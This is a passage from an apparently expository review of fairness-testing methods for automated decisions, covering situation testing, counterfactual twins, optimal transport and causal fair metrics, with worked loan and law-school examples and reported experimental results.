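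Álvarez and Ruggieri think the unadjusted comparator can work well when the relevant information has no link to the protected attribute, and they do not claim that the adjusted one is always better. When musicians audition behind a screen, for instance, the judges hear only the playing, which should not depend on the player's sex. But an employer who reads CVs without names may still be influenced by the applicant's school or extracurricular activities, which can reflect race or class. A comparator with an identical CV would then hide part of the disadvantage.

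### Situation testing

Situation testing began as a field method. An investigator pairs testers who match on every relevant characteristic except, say, race, has them apply for the same job, and compares the responses. In 2011, Thanh and colleagues adapted the method to search past decisions. Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, describe how the procedure works, as follows, for a complainant such as Ana.

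1. Find the k people in her own group whose features are closest to hers. They form the control group.
2. Find the k people in the other group whose features are closest to hers. They form the test group.
3. Subtract the share of the test group that the lender refused from the share of the control group that it refused. If the difference, Δp, exceeds a tolerance, usually zero, flag the case as potential discrimination.

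The distance between two people is the average of their distances on each feature. For a numerical feature, this is the difference between their values divided by the feature's range in the data. For a category such as occupation, it is 0 if they match and 1 if they do not. If salaries in the lender's files span 60 and savings span 30, Ana is (0/60 + 2/30)/2, or about 0.03, from Dan and (10/60 + 5/30)/2, or about 0.17, from Carl. Ben is at distance zero, so people like him enter the test group before anyone like Carl.

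Comparing several people on each side makes it less likely that the complaint rests on one odd decision. It also allows a significance test. Suppose the lender refused 12 of the 15 people in Ana's control group and 6 of the 15 in her test group. Then Δp = 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, and the lower limit of a one-sided 95 per cent confidence interval is

0.4 − 1.645 × √((0.8 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.6)/15) ≈ 0.13.

This is above zero, so the difference is statistically significant.

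The interval treats the neighbours as repeated trials of the same decision. That is doubtful when the decision-maker is a fixed formula, because two neighbours then receive different decisions only if their features differ. The interval is also unreliable when success rates are at or near 0 or 1. For one complainant in the experiment described below, all sixteen people in the control group were unsuccessful and all sixteen in the test group succeeded. The resulting interval runs from 1.00 to 1.00, which implies complete certainty that such a small sample cannot justify.

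Zhang, Wu and Wu, in *Situation Testing-Based Discrimination Discovery*, use a causal network to choose better neighbours. They keep only the features that directly cause the decision, and weight each difference by how much changing that feature would change the decision. Suppose a university rejects a short, light woman who applied for computer science with a grade of B. It admitted a tall, heavy man with the same subject and grade, and rejected a second man who has her grade, height and weight but applied for electrical engineering. If all features count equally, the second man is closer to her. But the causal network shows that height and weight do not affect admission, and without those features the first man is the closer match.

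The weights also change the distances between values of a single feature. If applicants with an A or a B have the same chance of admission and those with a C have no chance, A and B are close together and C is far from both. Other researchers have learned weights from past decisions without a causal network, so that features irrelevant to the outcome get little weight.

This is a clear improvement for detecting direct discrimination, in which the decision-maker uses the protected attribute itself. But the weights come from the decision-maker's own behaviour. If a lender refuses people because they live in a certain postcode, then postcode is a direct cause of the decision, and the method will select comparators with the same postcode. The lender refused them too, so the comparison will show no difference in treatment, even if the lender chose the postcode because of who lives there.

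*Causal Inference for Social Discrimination Reasoning* (2016) instead matches people by propensity score, the estimated probability that a person with given features belongs to the protected group. This method borrows from a branch of causal inference that treats group membership like a medical treatment, so each person has one outcome as a member of the group and another as a non-member. Only one can be observed. Makhlouf and colleagues explain that researchers approximate the other by matching or reweighting people.

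Ana and Ben have the same figures, so neither causal weights nor propensity scores distinguish between them. Both methods use causal reasoning to decide which features matter, but neither adjusts Ana's figures for the effect of belonging to her group.

### Searching near the counterfactual twin

Counterfactual situation testing makes that adjustment. Alvarez and Ruggieri still choose a control group of people similar to the complainant, but they choose a test group of people similar to her counterfactual twin, whose features they calculate by abduction, action and prediction. Ana's control group is still people in her own group with a salary of about 40 and savings of about 10. Her test group is now people like Carl, with a salary of about 50 and savings of about 15.

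Alvarez and Ruggieri tried the method on 5,000 artificial loan applicants, 1,712 of them women. They built the data to penalise women. Being a woman lowers salary by an average of $15,000. The lower salary reduces the account balance, and being a woman directly reduces it by a further $1,200 on average. The bank does not use the applicant's sex and approves an application if salary plus five times the balance exceeds $225,000.

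Alvarez and Ruggieri also ran their test on data from real applicants to American law schools, taken from the same survey as the counterfactual fairness experiment, but they invented the rule that decided admission. The table shows how many people each method flags when k = 15. Counterfactual fairness flags a person if their application fails but their twin's would succeed.

| Method | Women, artificial loans | Non-white applicants, law school | Women, law school |
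|---|---|---|---|
| Situation testing | 55 | 33 | 77 |
| Counterfactual situation testing, leaving out the complainant and twin | 288 | 256 | 78 |
| Counterfactual situation testing, including them | 420 | 286 | 99 |
| Counterfactual fairness | 376 | 231 | 56 |

In the loan test, the counterfactual version flags more than five times as many women as ordinary situation testing, including all 55 that the ordinary version flags. This is expected, because the method used the equations that generated the penalty. The result shows how much the choice of comparator matters when the causal model is right, but the test does not measure how well the method would work for a regulator who had to guess the equations.

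The bank ignores sex, so a man and a woman with exactly the same figures would get the same decision, and ordinary situation testing would flag nobody if the matches were perfect. It flags 55 cases because the nearest men are not exact matches. On average, the women in these control groups have a salary of $94,372 and a balance of $26,093, which puts them just below the bank's threshold. The men in the test groups have $96,182 and $26,347, which puts them just above it.

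### Why a counterfactually fair decision can still raise a flag

Counterfactual fairness and counterfactual situation testing can give conflicting results, because the first compares a woman with her twin and the second compares the people around them. Suppose the lender in the running example approves anyone whose salary and savings total at least 49. Ana has 50 and her twin Carl has 65, so both receive loans, and the decision on Ana is counterfactually fair. But the lender refuses some people close to Ana in her own group, who have totals of 47 or 48, while everyone close to Carl is well above the threshold. The test flags Ana's case because the refusal rate is higher around her than around Carl.

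Alvarez and Ruggieri describe a similar case in which the decision-maker refuses both the complainant and the twin, but the twin falls only just short and some of his neighbours succeed. In their loan data, though, the cases seem to be like Ana's. The version that includes the complainant and her twin flags 420 women, including all 376 counterfactual fairness cases. The other 44 women received the same decision as their twins would have. The reported averages for these 44 show no refusals in the test groups, which contain the twins, so the bank would have approved every twin and must have approved all 44 women too.

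For 31 of the 44, the difference is statistically significant. This difference may be good evidence that the bank's threshold disadvantages women more in that income range, but it is strange to call a woman who got her loan a victim of individual discrimination. A regulator could reasonably use the flag to investigate the bank, but it would give the woman little basis for a personal complaint.

Conflicts also arise in the other direction. Leaving out the complainant and her twin reduces the number of flagged women from 420 to 288, and all 132 who drop out are counterfactual fairness cases. In one such case, the bank refused the woman and would have approved her twin, but refused all 15 men nearest to the twin. Alvarez and Ruggieri think such a case may not represent a wider pattern, but they also acknowledge that real men may be the wrong standard for judging what would have happened to her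 in a fairer world.

The choice of k also affects the results. With k = 250, the method flags 534 women when it leaves out the pair, compared with 204 for ordinary situation testing. If k were large enough to include everybody, Δp would be the difference between the two groups' overall refusal rates for every complainant, and the method would test for statistical parity instead of individual treatment.

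### The law school results

The invented admission rule adds 0.6 times an applicant's college grades to 0.4 times their entrance exam score, then admits anyone whose total exceeds 20.8. This threshold comes from the median grades and scores of students entering a top law school, and only 505 applicants pass it. Grades have the larger weight, but their maximum is 4, compared with 48 for the exam. Grades therefore contribute at most 2.4 points, and the exam score largely determines who is admitted.

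The results differ so much between race and sex because changing an applicant's race moves the admission score much more than changing their sex. In the causal model that Álvarez and Ruggieri fitted for *Mutatis Mutandis*, being non-white lowers the exam score by 4.64 points and grades by 0.22. A non-white applicant's white twin therefore scores about 2 points higher under the admission rule, a large difference near the threshold of 20.8. Being a woman lowers the exam score by 0.61 but raises grades by 0.13, so a woman's male twin scores less than 0.2 points higher.

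Because the adjustment is so small, the two methods search for men in nearly the same place. They flag almost the same number of women when k = 15. Álvarez and Ruggieri report that when k = 25, ordinary situation testing flags slightly more women than the counterfactual method (117 against 106), so the counterfactual method does not always find more cases. For race, however, the counterfactual method flags 296 people when k = 25, while ordinary situation testing flags 40.

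The figures for race may be unreliable because they depend on the Level 3 model of these students, which failed Rosenblatt and Witter's test. If the model places the twins wrongly, the test groups contain the wrong people. Alvarez and Ruggieri regard a causal model as the parties' agreed view of the problem, not necessarily the only correct one. That is a sensible way to use a model in a negotiation, but a law school that disputed this one would also have grounds to dispute most of the 256 cases.

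In the same data, the count depends on how the group is defined. Alvarez and Ruggieri compare two tests for non-white women. The first requires a case to show discrimination by race and, separately, by sex. The second treats non-white women as a single group and compares them with everyone else. With k = 15, the first test flags 8 women and the second flags 130. They take this as support for legal scholars' concern that testing each attribute separately misses discrimination against people who belong to both groups.

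The gap is this large partly because only 78 women of any race pass the separate test for sex, so the combined requirement could not have flagged more than 78. The example still shows that someone can have a strong case as a non-white woman and a weak one as a woman.

### Keeping a person's rank

The causal methods above need equations to calculate a twin. Another method gives the counterpart the same rank in the other group. If Ana's salary is the median for her group, her counterpart has the median salary of the other group. Alvarez and Ruggieri mention two such proposals. Plečko and Meinshausen (2020) use quantile regression, which estimates the value a person at a given rank would have, and Bothmann and colleagues (2023) use residuals, the parts of each figure that a regression does not explain.

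When there are several features, the analyst takes them in the order of the causal graph and ranks each person's value for a feature among people with the same values for that feature's causes. In the loan example, suppose the noise terms have a median of zero and the same distribution in both groups.

1. Ana's salary of 40 is the median in her group. The median outside it is 50.
2. Among members of her group who earn 40, median savings are 0.3 × 40 − 2 = 10, so Ana is at the median again. Among people outside the group who earn 50, median savings are 15.

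Her counterpart has a salary of 50 and savings of 15, which are Carl's figures. The method agrees with the causal calculation because a higher noise term always means a higher rank and the noise terms have the same distribution in both groups.

If salaries are more spread out in one group than in the other, matching people by rank gives different counterparts than matching them by distance from the average. Suppose salaries follow a bell curve in both groups, with an average of 40 and a standard deviation of 5 in Ana's group, and an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 outside it. An applicant from Ana's group earns 45, which is 5 above the group's average. If we keep that distance, the applicant's counterpart earns 55. If we keep the applicant's rank, the counterpart is one standard deviation above the average and earns 60. We cannot tell from the two groups' records which is right,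 because nobody appears in both groups.

Rank preservation is therefore the assumption that if two members of one group had belonged to the other group instead, the same person would still be ahead. Silva's example of Eva and Fay violates this assumption because Fay earns more than Eva inside the group but would earn less outside it.

### Optimal transport

Optimal transport constructs counterparts for a whole group at once. It looks for a rule T that moves each member of one group to a position in the other, such that the moved members have exactly the other group's distribution of features. Among all such rules, it chooses the one with the lowest total cost. If cost is the squared distance, the problem is to minimise

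E‖X − T(X)‖²,

where X stands for the features of a random member of the first group and E for the average. FlipTest, which Black and colleagues proposed in 2020, uses such a mapping to find people whose decision changes when the model assesses their counterpart instead. It needs no causal model.

In the loan example, this method also sends Ana to Carl. If the noise terms have the same distribution in both groups, the groups' joint distributions of salary and savings are identical except for a shift of (10, 5). Any rule that turns one distribution into the other has to move people by (10, 5) on average. The average squared distance cannot be less than the squared length of this average move, which is 10² + 5² = 125. Moving everyone by (10, 5) achieves this minimum, so Ana moves from (40, 10) to (50, 15).

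*Transport-based Counterfactual Models* (2021) proves more generally that optimal transport maps recover causal effects under specific assumptions. It also proposes a version of counterfactual fairness that compares people with their transported counterparts instead of their causal twins. This version suits an analyst who has good records of both groups but no agreed equations. However, whether the transported counterparts match the causal twins depends on assumptions that those records cannot confirm.

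A causal model and optimal transport can choose different counterparts. Suppose Eva and Fay are the only members of their group, earning 40 and 45, and the other group consists of two people earning 60 and 46. According to the causal model, Eva would have earned 60 and Fay 46, which gives a total squared distance of 20² + 1² = 401. Optimal transport instead matches Eva with 46 and Fay with 60, because this reduces the total to 6² + 15² = 261. With one feature, the rule that minimizes total squared distance always keeps people in the same order, so it cannot represent an effect that reorders them.

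A hidden common cause produces another kind of error. Suppose that belonging to Ana's group lowers salary by only 6, and that the other 4 of the gap arises because its members are younger, for reasons unrelated to membership. If the lender does not record age, its files could look the same as before. Transport would still move Ana to (50, 15), since it uses only the two groups' figures. But her twin would be her age and earn 46, with savings of 0.3 × 46 = 13.8. Carl's extra salary of 4 would come from his greater age. Rank matching would make the same mistake.

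A more familiar problem is how the cost function weights each feature. The weights make no difference when the groups differ by a simple shift, as in the loan example, but in other cases they can determine who is matched with whom. For example, two members of the disadvantaged group might have salary and savings of (44, 10) and (40, 12), and two people outside it might have (51, 17) and (50, 14).

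| Pairing | Cost with equal weights | Cost with salary counted double |
|---|---|---|
| (44, 10) with (50, 14), and (40, 12) with (51, 17) | 198 | 355 |
| (44, 10) with (51, 17), and (40, 12) with (50, 14) | 202 | 351 |

The first pairing has the smaller total squared difference when salary and savings are weighted equally, but the second does if squared differences in salary count double. The analyst therefore has to decide how much salary matters relative to savings, as with a hand-specified metric. Optimal transport makes that choice less visible, because the analyst presents it as part of the calculation rather than as a judgement about who is similar.

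Sequential transport moves one feature at a time, so the analyst does not have to choose how to weight salary against savings. It first moves salaries from one group's distribution to the other's, and then moves savings among people with corresponding salaries. Each step involves a single number, so the optimal move preserves rank, and the procedure amounts to the rank matching described above. But the analyst must decide which feature to move first, usually by consulting the causal graph. Sequential transport therefore needs less causal knowledge than a full set of equations but more than FlipTest.

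### Matching on features chosen in advance

Some recent work returns to comparing real people, without causal graphs. Popoola and Sheppard (2025), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, match each loan applicant with the nearest person in the other group who has the same recorded outcome. They measure distance only on financial features, which they define as features that reflect ability to repay, are permitted by lending law, and are not strong proxies for a protected attribute. Income and credit score normally qualify, while home address does not. If nobody is close enough, the applicant has no match.

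Popoola and Sheppard chose this method because changing only the race in a person's record can produce an unrealistic person. In a segregated city, for example, few people of the other race may live at that address. Matching with a real person avoids this problem because that person's combination of features exists. They say they do not claim the match is a valid causal counterfactual.

Popoola and Sheppard use the matches to compare a model's reasoning as well as its decisions. A lender's model might approve two similar applicants by different standards, one mainly for her income and credit score and the other mainly for his employment history and collateral. To detect this, they use integrated gradients, a method that divides a model's score among the input features according to how much each one moves the score away from a reference point.

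The reference point must be the same for both people. Suppose one applicant earns $60,000 in a group that averages $50,000, and her match earns $62,000 in a group that averages $55,000. If each income is measured from its own group's average, the contributions of income are in the ratio 10 to 7, even if the model treats income identically for everyone. If both incomes are measured from $50,000, the ratio is 10 to 12, which reflects the match's higher income.

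Popoola and Sheppard tested models on artificial data and three real datasets, including American mortgage records. They report that models with fair outcomes still reached their decisions in quite different ways for matched applicants. Penalizing these differences during training reduced them substantially but modestly lowered performance.

Their matches are *ceteris paribus* comparators. If salary and savings are the financial features, Ana's match is Ben when they have the same recorded outcome. The method could reveal that a model relies on different features for Ana and Ben, but it takes Ana's lower salary as given. Whether it should depends on why her group earns less, and the definition of a financial feature does not address that.

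Requiring matched people to have the same outcome helps pair equally good risks if the outcome is repayment, although lenders observe repayment only for applicants they approved. If the outcome is a past approval decision, the requirement can hide earlier discrimination. Suppose the lender used to demand more of Ana's group, and it refused Ana but approved Ben on the same figures. Ben could not be Ana's match because their outcomes differ. The method would instead look for someone outside her group whom the lender had also refused, perhaps a person with a much lower salary. It would never compare Ana with Ben, even though his approval shows that the lender treated her unfairly.

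## Distances built from a causal model

A lender that finds Ana's counterfactual twin knows how it should treat that pair of applicants, but individual fairness needs a distance between every pair. Counterfactual fairness does not define a distance between people who are not twins, such as Ben and Dan. A causal fair metric is a distance between any two people that is zero for counterfactual twins and varies continuously with the non-protected noise terms.

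### What a metric on recorded features misses

Most hand-specified metrics compare recorded features and ignore what produced them. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) shows that under such a metric, a company that discriminates can pass the Lipschitz condition while one that does not discriminate fails it.

In Plečko and Bareinboim's example, two companies give job candidates an aptitude test and then a hiring score. The metric is the difference between two candidates' test results. Company A adds a point to the hiring score of every candidate of one sex. A hidden factor linked to sex, assumed to be age, happens to lower the same candidates' hiring scores by a point. Candidates with equal test results therefore have equal expected hiring scores, so Company A meets the individual fairness criterion.

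Company B ignores sex and rewards only preparation. Preparation raises test results, but the hidden factor also adds a point to the results of one sex. Among candidates with the same result, members of that sex have therefore prepared less, and the company scores them a point lower on average, so it fails.

Company A passes only because two effects cancel exactly, which would be a remarkable coincidence in practice. Company B's failure requires no such coincidence, because any hidden factor that raises one sex's test results without improving what the company rewards would cause it.

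Plečko and Bareinboim prove that if no hidden factor affects both the decision and the other variables, the Lipschitz condition with a metric that ignores the protected attribute rules out any direct effect of that attribute on the decision. Other influences can remain, as in their example of a company that hires accountants based on a test. Women do better than men of the same age, but younger candidates do worse, and the women who apply are younger because women tend to leave the profession earlier. The two differences cancel, so both sexes have the same distribution of results and the company hires them at the same rate.

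This company satisfies individual fairness if the metric is the difference in test results. Yet the hiring rates are equal because an age difference worth 14 percentage points cancels an equal and opposite effect of sex on test results. The test results are the same whether women leave early for work they prefer or because employers drive them out, but the cancellation may be acceptable in the first case and looks unfair in the second.

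Plečko and Bareinboim argue that including every variable in the metric creates a different problem. Dwork and colleagues had shown that the gap between two groups' approval rates is small if the groups are close under the metric, as measured by optimal transport distance. When the metric covers every variable and that distance is zero, the protected attribute must be unrelated to all the other variables. A lender could then never rely on a feature that differs between groups, even one that the law accepts as a business necessity. This is an objection to requiring a distance of zero, which individual fairness alone does not do. A lender can include every variable in the metric and still approve fewer members of a group with lower savings.

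### Two properties and a construction

Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2024), in *Bridging Causality, Individual Fairness, and Adversarial Robustness*, define a causal fair metric d by two properties.

1. The distance between a person and each of their counterfactual twins is zero, and no other pair is at distance zero.
2. If one adds a small amount δ to a person's non-protected noise terms and reruns the equations, the distance between the old record and the new one varies continuously with δ.

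The second property concerns changes to noise terms because a change to one feature can spread to others. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Through the Lens of Structural Causal Models* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2025) illustrates this with education and income. Two people count as similar if their differences in education and income add up to less than 0.1. Suppose someone's noise term for education rises by 0.05. If education does not affect income, the old and new records differ by 0.05 and count as similar. If each unit of education adds two units of income, income also rises by 0.1. The person no longer counts as similar to their former self, because an ordinary metric adds the change in education and its effect on income as if they were separate changes, giving a total difference of 0.15.

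To build a causal fair metric, an analyst who knows the equations can proceed as follows, here for Ana and Ben.

1. Recover the noise terms (U1, U2) from each record. They are (0, 0) for Ana and (−10, −2) for Ben.
2. Keep the protected attribute as observed and place it beside them, which gives (1, 0, 0) for Ana and (0, −10, −2) for Ben.
3. Project the protected attribute out, meaning drop that coordinate.
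4. Measure the distance between what remains. The unweighted Euclidean distance is √(10² + 2²), or about 10.2.

Step 3 undoes step 2 in this example, but step 2 matters when the protected attribute has causes of its own. Suppose the attribute is marital status, and the equations never produce a divorced fifteen-year-old. If a fifteen-year-old's status is changed to "divorced", no combination of noise terms can generate the resulting twin, so the twin would have no position in a space made only of noise terms. Keeping the attribute as observed gives the twin a position.

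| Applicant | Salary | Savings | Noise terms | Plain distance from Ana | Noise distance from Ana |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carl | 50 | 15 | (0, 0) | about 11.2 | 0 |
| Dan | 40 | 12 | (−10, 0) | 2 | 10 |
| Ben | 40 | 10 | (−10, −2) | 0 | about 10.2 |

The new distances reverse the order of the plain ones. Suppose the lender again divides distances by 20 and approves Ana with probability 0.6. Carl's probability must now be 0.6, while Ben's can be anything from about 0.09 to 1. Under the plain metric, Ben's had to equal Ana's. The new metric also constrains pairs who are not twins. Ben and Dan are 2 apart in their noise terms, so their probabilities can differ by at most 0.1, whereas counterfactual fairness allowed the lender to approve one and refuse the other.

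Ehyaei and colleagues prove that every causal fair metric has this general form:

d(v, v′) = d_X(φ(v), φ(v′)),

where φ turns a record into its non-protected noise terms and d_X is some distance between them. The proof rests on the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The distance from Ana to Ben is at most the distance from Ana to Carl plus that from Carl to Ben. Ana and Carl are twins, so the first leg is zero. Running the argument the other way shows that Carl is no further from Ben than Ana is. Ana and Carl are therefore equally far from Ben, and group membership makes no difference to the distance.

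If d_X comes from an inner product, the metric is a Mahalanobis distance computed on noise terms. Let q be the vector from step 2. The squared distance is then

(q − q′)ᵀ Σ (q − q′),

where Σ is a matrix that assigns zero weight to the protected attribute. For Ana and Ben, q − q′ is (1, 10, 2). With weights of 0, 1 and 1 on the diagonal of Σ, the result is 0 + 100 + 4 = 104, the square of 10.2.

The representation result provides no basis for choosing d_X. The definition in the 2025 paper is even looser. It drops the requirement that only twins be at distance zero, so a metric that puts everybody at distance zero satisfies it.

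Path-specific fairness leaves open which effects of the protected attribute count as unfair, but both definitions fix that choice. Their twins differ in everything that the attribute affects, so Ana's twin is always Carl. A lender who believes that the salary gap should count in the decision would want Dan at distance zero from Ana and would have to change the definition.

### The people near Ana

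Training methods based on this metric need the set of people within a given distance of each applicant. Ehyaei and colleagues prove that this set is a union of balls, one around each twin. For a distance of 5 from Ana, the set contains everyone whose noise terms satisfy U1² + U2² ≤ 25, whether or not they belong to her group.

In terms of salary and savings, the first ball is centred on Ana's figures of (40, 10) and the second on Carl's of (50, 15). An applicant with noise terms (3, 4) is exactly 5 away. That applicant has a salary of 43 and savings of 14.9 if inside the group, or a salary of 53 and savings of 19.9 if outside it. Plotted by salary and savings, the balls become slanted ellipses because people who earn more also save more. Ben is in neither ball, although his figures match Ana's. Carl has the same neighbours as Ana, and if the distance shrinks to zero, only the twins are left.

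Ehyaei and colleagues use these sets to define the unfair area, the share of people who have someone within the chosen distance who receives the opposite decision. Suppose a lender approves anyone whose salary and savings total at least 60, and each person's total differs from their twin's by 15. At distance zero, the unfair area counts members of the disadvantaged group with totals from 45 up to 60, whose twins get loans, and people outside the group with totals from 60 up to 75, whose twins do not.

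Ehyaei, Mohammadi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Adversarial Perturbations for Individual Fairness and Robustness in Heterogeneous Data Spaces* that reversing the refusals in this area makes the decisions counterfactually fair for both sets of people at once. In the example, the lender would lower the threshold for Ana's group to 45. An unfair area would still remain at larger distances. Two members of the group with totals of 44 and 46 may have nearly identical noise terms, yet the lender would refuse one and approve the other. Counterfactual fairness therefore does not imply the Lipschitz condition under a causal fair metric, although satisfying that condition does imply counterfactual fairness.

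### Training against the worst case

The training methods borrow from research on adversarial robustness, which aims to stop small, deliberate changes to the input from altering a model's output. A standard remedy is to train the model on the most damaging change within a fixed distance. In the 2023 paper, Ehyaei and colleagues replace the usual distance with the causal one. They look for the classifier h that minimises the average, over the training records (v, y), of

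max ℓ(h(w), y), taken over all w within distance Δ of v.

Here y is the recorded outcome, such as repayment, and ℓ is the loss, which is large when the prediction is far from the outcome. For Ana, the worst case might be a record close to hers or one close to Carl's.

Solving this problem directly worked badly. On artificial data from a linear causal model, it left 90 per cent of people in the unfair area, compared with 44 per cent after ordinary training. The researchers therefore proposed CAPIFY, which adds a penalty to the ordinary loss. The penalty has three parts:

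- the largest loss on any of the person's twins
- how steeply the loss changes as the non-protected noise terms change
- how far the loss departs from a straight line within the chosen distance

The first part pushes the classifier towards treating twins alike, and the others discourage abrupt changes near each person.

The penalty assigns the person's own outcome to the twin. If Ana defaulted, training treats Carl's figures as those of a defaulter too, even though someone with an extra 10 in salary might have repaid. This helps bring the two predictions closer, but it assumes that group membership would not have changed the outcome.

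CAPIFY needs the structural equations to compute twins, but ECAPIFY, from the 2024 paper, does not. Ehyaei and colleagues prove that the metric cannot be learned from records alone when the true equations are unknown, so ECAPIFY learns it from pairs of people labelled for similarity and uses it to estimate the twins. It then changes the recorded features directly around each twin, because without the equations it cannot trace how a change in one noise term would affect the features. An increase in salary, for example, would no longer raise savings.

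The 2025 version considers changes to the whole population instead of separate changes to each person. It measures the largest average loss an adversary could cause by moving applicants to other records, if the average distance moved is at most δ. The adversary can move some people far and leave others where they are. The causal metric determines these distances, so swapping anyone with their twin adds nothing to the average. Researchers call this approach distributionally robust optimisation.

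For linear equations and many common loss functions, Ehyaei and colleagues derive the worst case exactly, which spares the computer from searching for it. If a lender scores applicants by salary plus savings, a unit of U1 raises the score by 1.3 (1 through salary and 0.3 through savings) and a unit of U2 raises it by 1. The worst-case loss is

average loss when everyone takes the place of their worst twin + δ × L × √(1.3² + 1²),

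where L is the steepest rate at which the loss can rise with the score. The first term penalises the gap of 15 between Ana's score and Carl's. The lender can remove that gap by adding 15 points for members of her group, the same adjustment that makes a score counterfactually fair. The second term penalises a score that responds strongly to small differences between people.

### Results on Adult, COMPAS and artificial data

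The researchers tested these methods on Adult, which contains American census records, and COMPAS, which contains records on criminal defendants in Florida. They treated sex as the protected attribute in both, although COMPAS is better known for disputes about race. They also used artificial data from their own causal models and repeated each experiment 100 times. The table compares CAPIFY and the distributionally robust method with ordinary training, and gives the unfair area at a distance of 0.05.

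| Method and data | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, fair method | Unfair area, ordinary | Unfair area, fair method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAPIFY, Adult | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| CAPIFY, COMPAS | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| CAPIFY, artificial linear | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| CAPIFY, artificial non-linear | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| CAPIFY, artificial loans | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
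| Robust method, Adult | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Robust method, COMPAS | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| Robust method, artificial linear | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.04 |

CAPIFY reduced the unfair area on Adult by two-thirds and lost only two points of accuracy. On non-linear data, however, the classifier was wrong more often than right, and more than a third of people remained in the unfair area.

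A classifier that gives everyone the same answer has an unfair area of zero, so a small unfair area means little unless the predictions are also useful. The Matthews correlation measures how good the predictions are, with 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. With CAPIFY, it fell from 0.53 to 0.49 on Adult and from 0.35 to 0.25 on COMPAS. The loss on COMPAS is therefore more serious than the five-point drop in accuracy suggests.

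The distributionally robust method did very well on COMPAS and on the linear data. On Adult, it lowered accuracy by six points and the unfair area by one point. Ordinary training had an unfair area of only 0.05 on that dataset, compared with 0.21 in the CAPIFY experiment. The later experiment used logistic regression instead of a neural network and fitted linear causal equations to the records. The measured unfairness of ordinary training therefore depends heavily on such choices.

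For ECAPIFY, Ehyaei and colleagues first tested whether a neural network could learn the metric. They generated 10,000 samples from each causal model and tried three kinds of label: the exact distance between two people, whether two people were close, and which of two people was closer to a third. They then measured how often the learned metric correctly identified whether two people were within a given distance. The results for Adult were as follows.

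| Kind of label | Accuracy at distance 0.1 | Accuracy at distance 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact distance | 0.948 | 0.955 |
| Close or not close | 0.822 | 0.825 |
| Which of two is closer | 0.619 | 0.805 |

Giving the network the number of noise terms and the way to measure distance between them also raised average accuracy, from 0.882 to 0.983 with exact distances and from 0.812 to 0.845 with labels marking pairs as close or not. When the network was trained only on comparisons, discouraging correlations between its coordinates raised accuracy from 0.669 to 0.763. ECAPIFY, trained with a learned metric, reduced the unfair area about as much as CAPIFY did with the known equations.

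For Adult and COMPAS, the researchers built equations on a causal graph from Nabi and Shpitser, used them to calculate distances, and turned the distances into labels. No person judged the pairs in any of the tests, so the tests show that a network can recover a metric its designers have assumed, given enough labels that follow it perfectly, but not that the metric matches anyone's view of who is similar. Ehyaei and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked real datasets for this purpose, and they expect exact distances to be unavailable in many practical settings.

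The unfair area has the same limitation. The researchers measured it with the causal model that CAPIFY and the robust method used during training, whereas ordinary training did not use that model.

### What the construction assumes

All three papers assume causal sufficiency, meaning that the noise terms are independent and no hidden common cause links the variables. Suppose again that membership in Ana's group lowers salary by 6, and that the remaining 4 of the gap arises because its members are younger. With the correct effect of 6, Ana's noise term for salary is −4 and Carl's is 0, so they are 4 apart. A lender who does not record age and attributes the whole gap to membership would calculate a distance of zero between them.

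The Adult and COMPAS datasets give reason to doubt the assumption. In the 2025 equations for Adult, sex, age, country and marital status have no causes and are independent of one another, so age has no effect on marital status. In the equations for COMPAS, sex, age and race are likewise independent. But Plečko and Bareinboim tested for independence in the same datasets and rejected it for several pairs, with all p-values below 0.001. In Adult, they rejected it between sex and age and between sex and race. In COMPAS, they rejected it between race and age and between race and sex. Neither dataset records what might explain these associations.

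Associations among recorded variables do not necessarily misplace the twins, because a regression for education can still adjust for age and sex together. But they weaken the case for treating the noise terms as unrelated coordinates, and they make it more likely that some hidden cause also affects education or earnings.

The construction also requires invertible equations, so that each record corresponds to exactly one set of noise terms. The loan model meets this condition because each noise term is added on. If the lender recorded only whether an applicant had any savings, many values of U2 would fit the same record, and the applicant would have no single position from which to measure distance. The 2023 and 2025 papers avoid this problem by assuming additive noise, though Ehyaei and colleagues accept that this assumption may not capture all real causal relationships. For example, it rules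 out cases such as Eva and Fay, in which group membership lowers salaries by different amounts for reasons that no recorded variable explains.

The 2025 paper proves that, even when the metric has to be estimated, the trained model approaches the best available one as the sample grows, provided that the error in the estimated metric shrinks at a known rate. The theorem does not supply a reliable way to estimate the metric, so it is useful only once an analyst has one.

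Finally, someone still has to specify the distance between two values of a noise term. The 2024 paper assumes that "domain experts" provide a distance for each noise term, so the distance between any two people who aren't twins still depends on choices made by hand.

Gus is outside Ana's group, earns 50 and has savings of 11. His noise terms are (0, −4), so he is at a distance of 4 from Ana, while Dan is at a distance of 10. If an expert decides that differences in the savings term should count three times as much, Gus is at a distance of 12 and Dan is closer to Ana.

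The expert's task is also harder than before. Most people can judge whether a salary difference of 10 matters for a loan, but U1 is whatever the equation leaves unexplained, which may include skill, working hours, local wages, illness or luck. The 2025 paper calls such terms "intrinsic talents" in its example, but nothing in the equations justifies that name. If illness lowered Dan's salary, the metric would still count the shortfall as a difference between him and Ana.

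The contents of U1 also depend on which variables the analyst includes. If the lender added education to the model, part of Dan's shortfall might move from the noise term for salary to the one for education. The expert would then have to set new weights, and Dan's distance from Ana could change even though neither of them had changed.

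## Similarity in learned representations

With a causal fair metric, an expert must decide how much a difference in a noise term matters. A lender can avoid that step by using a trained model that converts each applicant's record into a vector, with the distance between two vectors serving as the distance between the applicants. Researchers have trained such models with different aims, such as hiding group membership, preserving differences in qualifications, or following a regulator's rule. The aim largely determines which applicants the model places near Ana.

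### Prototypes

Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, wanted to drop the assumption that someone supplies the metric in advance. Three of the five researchers had also worked on the original proposal for individual fairness. Their method creates a small number of prototypes, which are artificial records, and describes each person by how close they are to each prototype. A person x belongs to prototype v_k with probability

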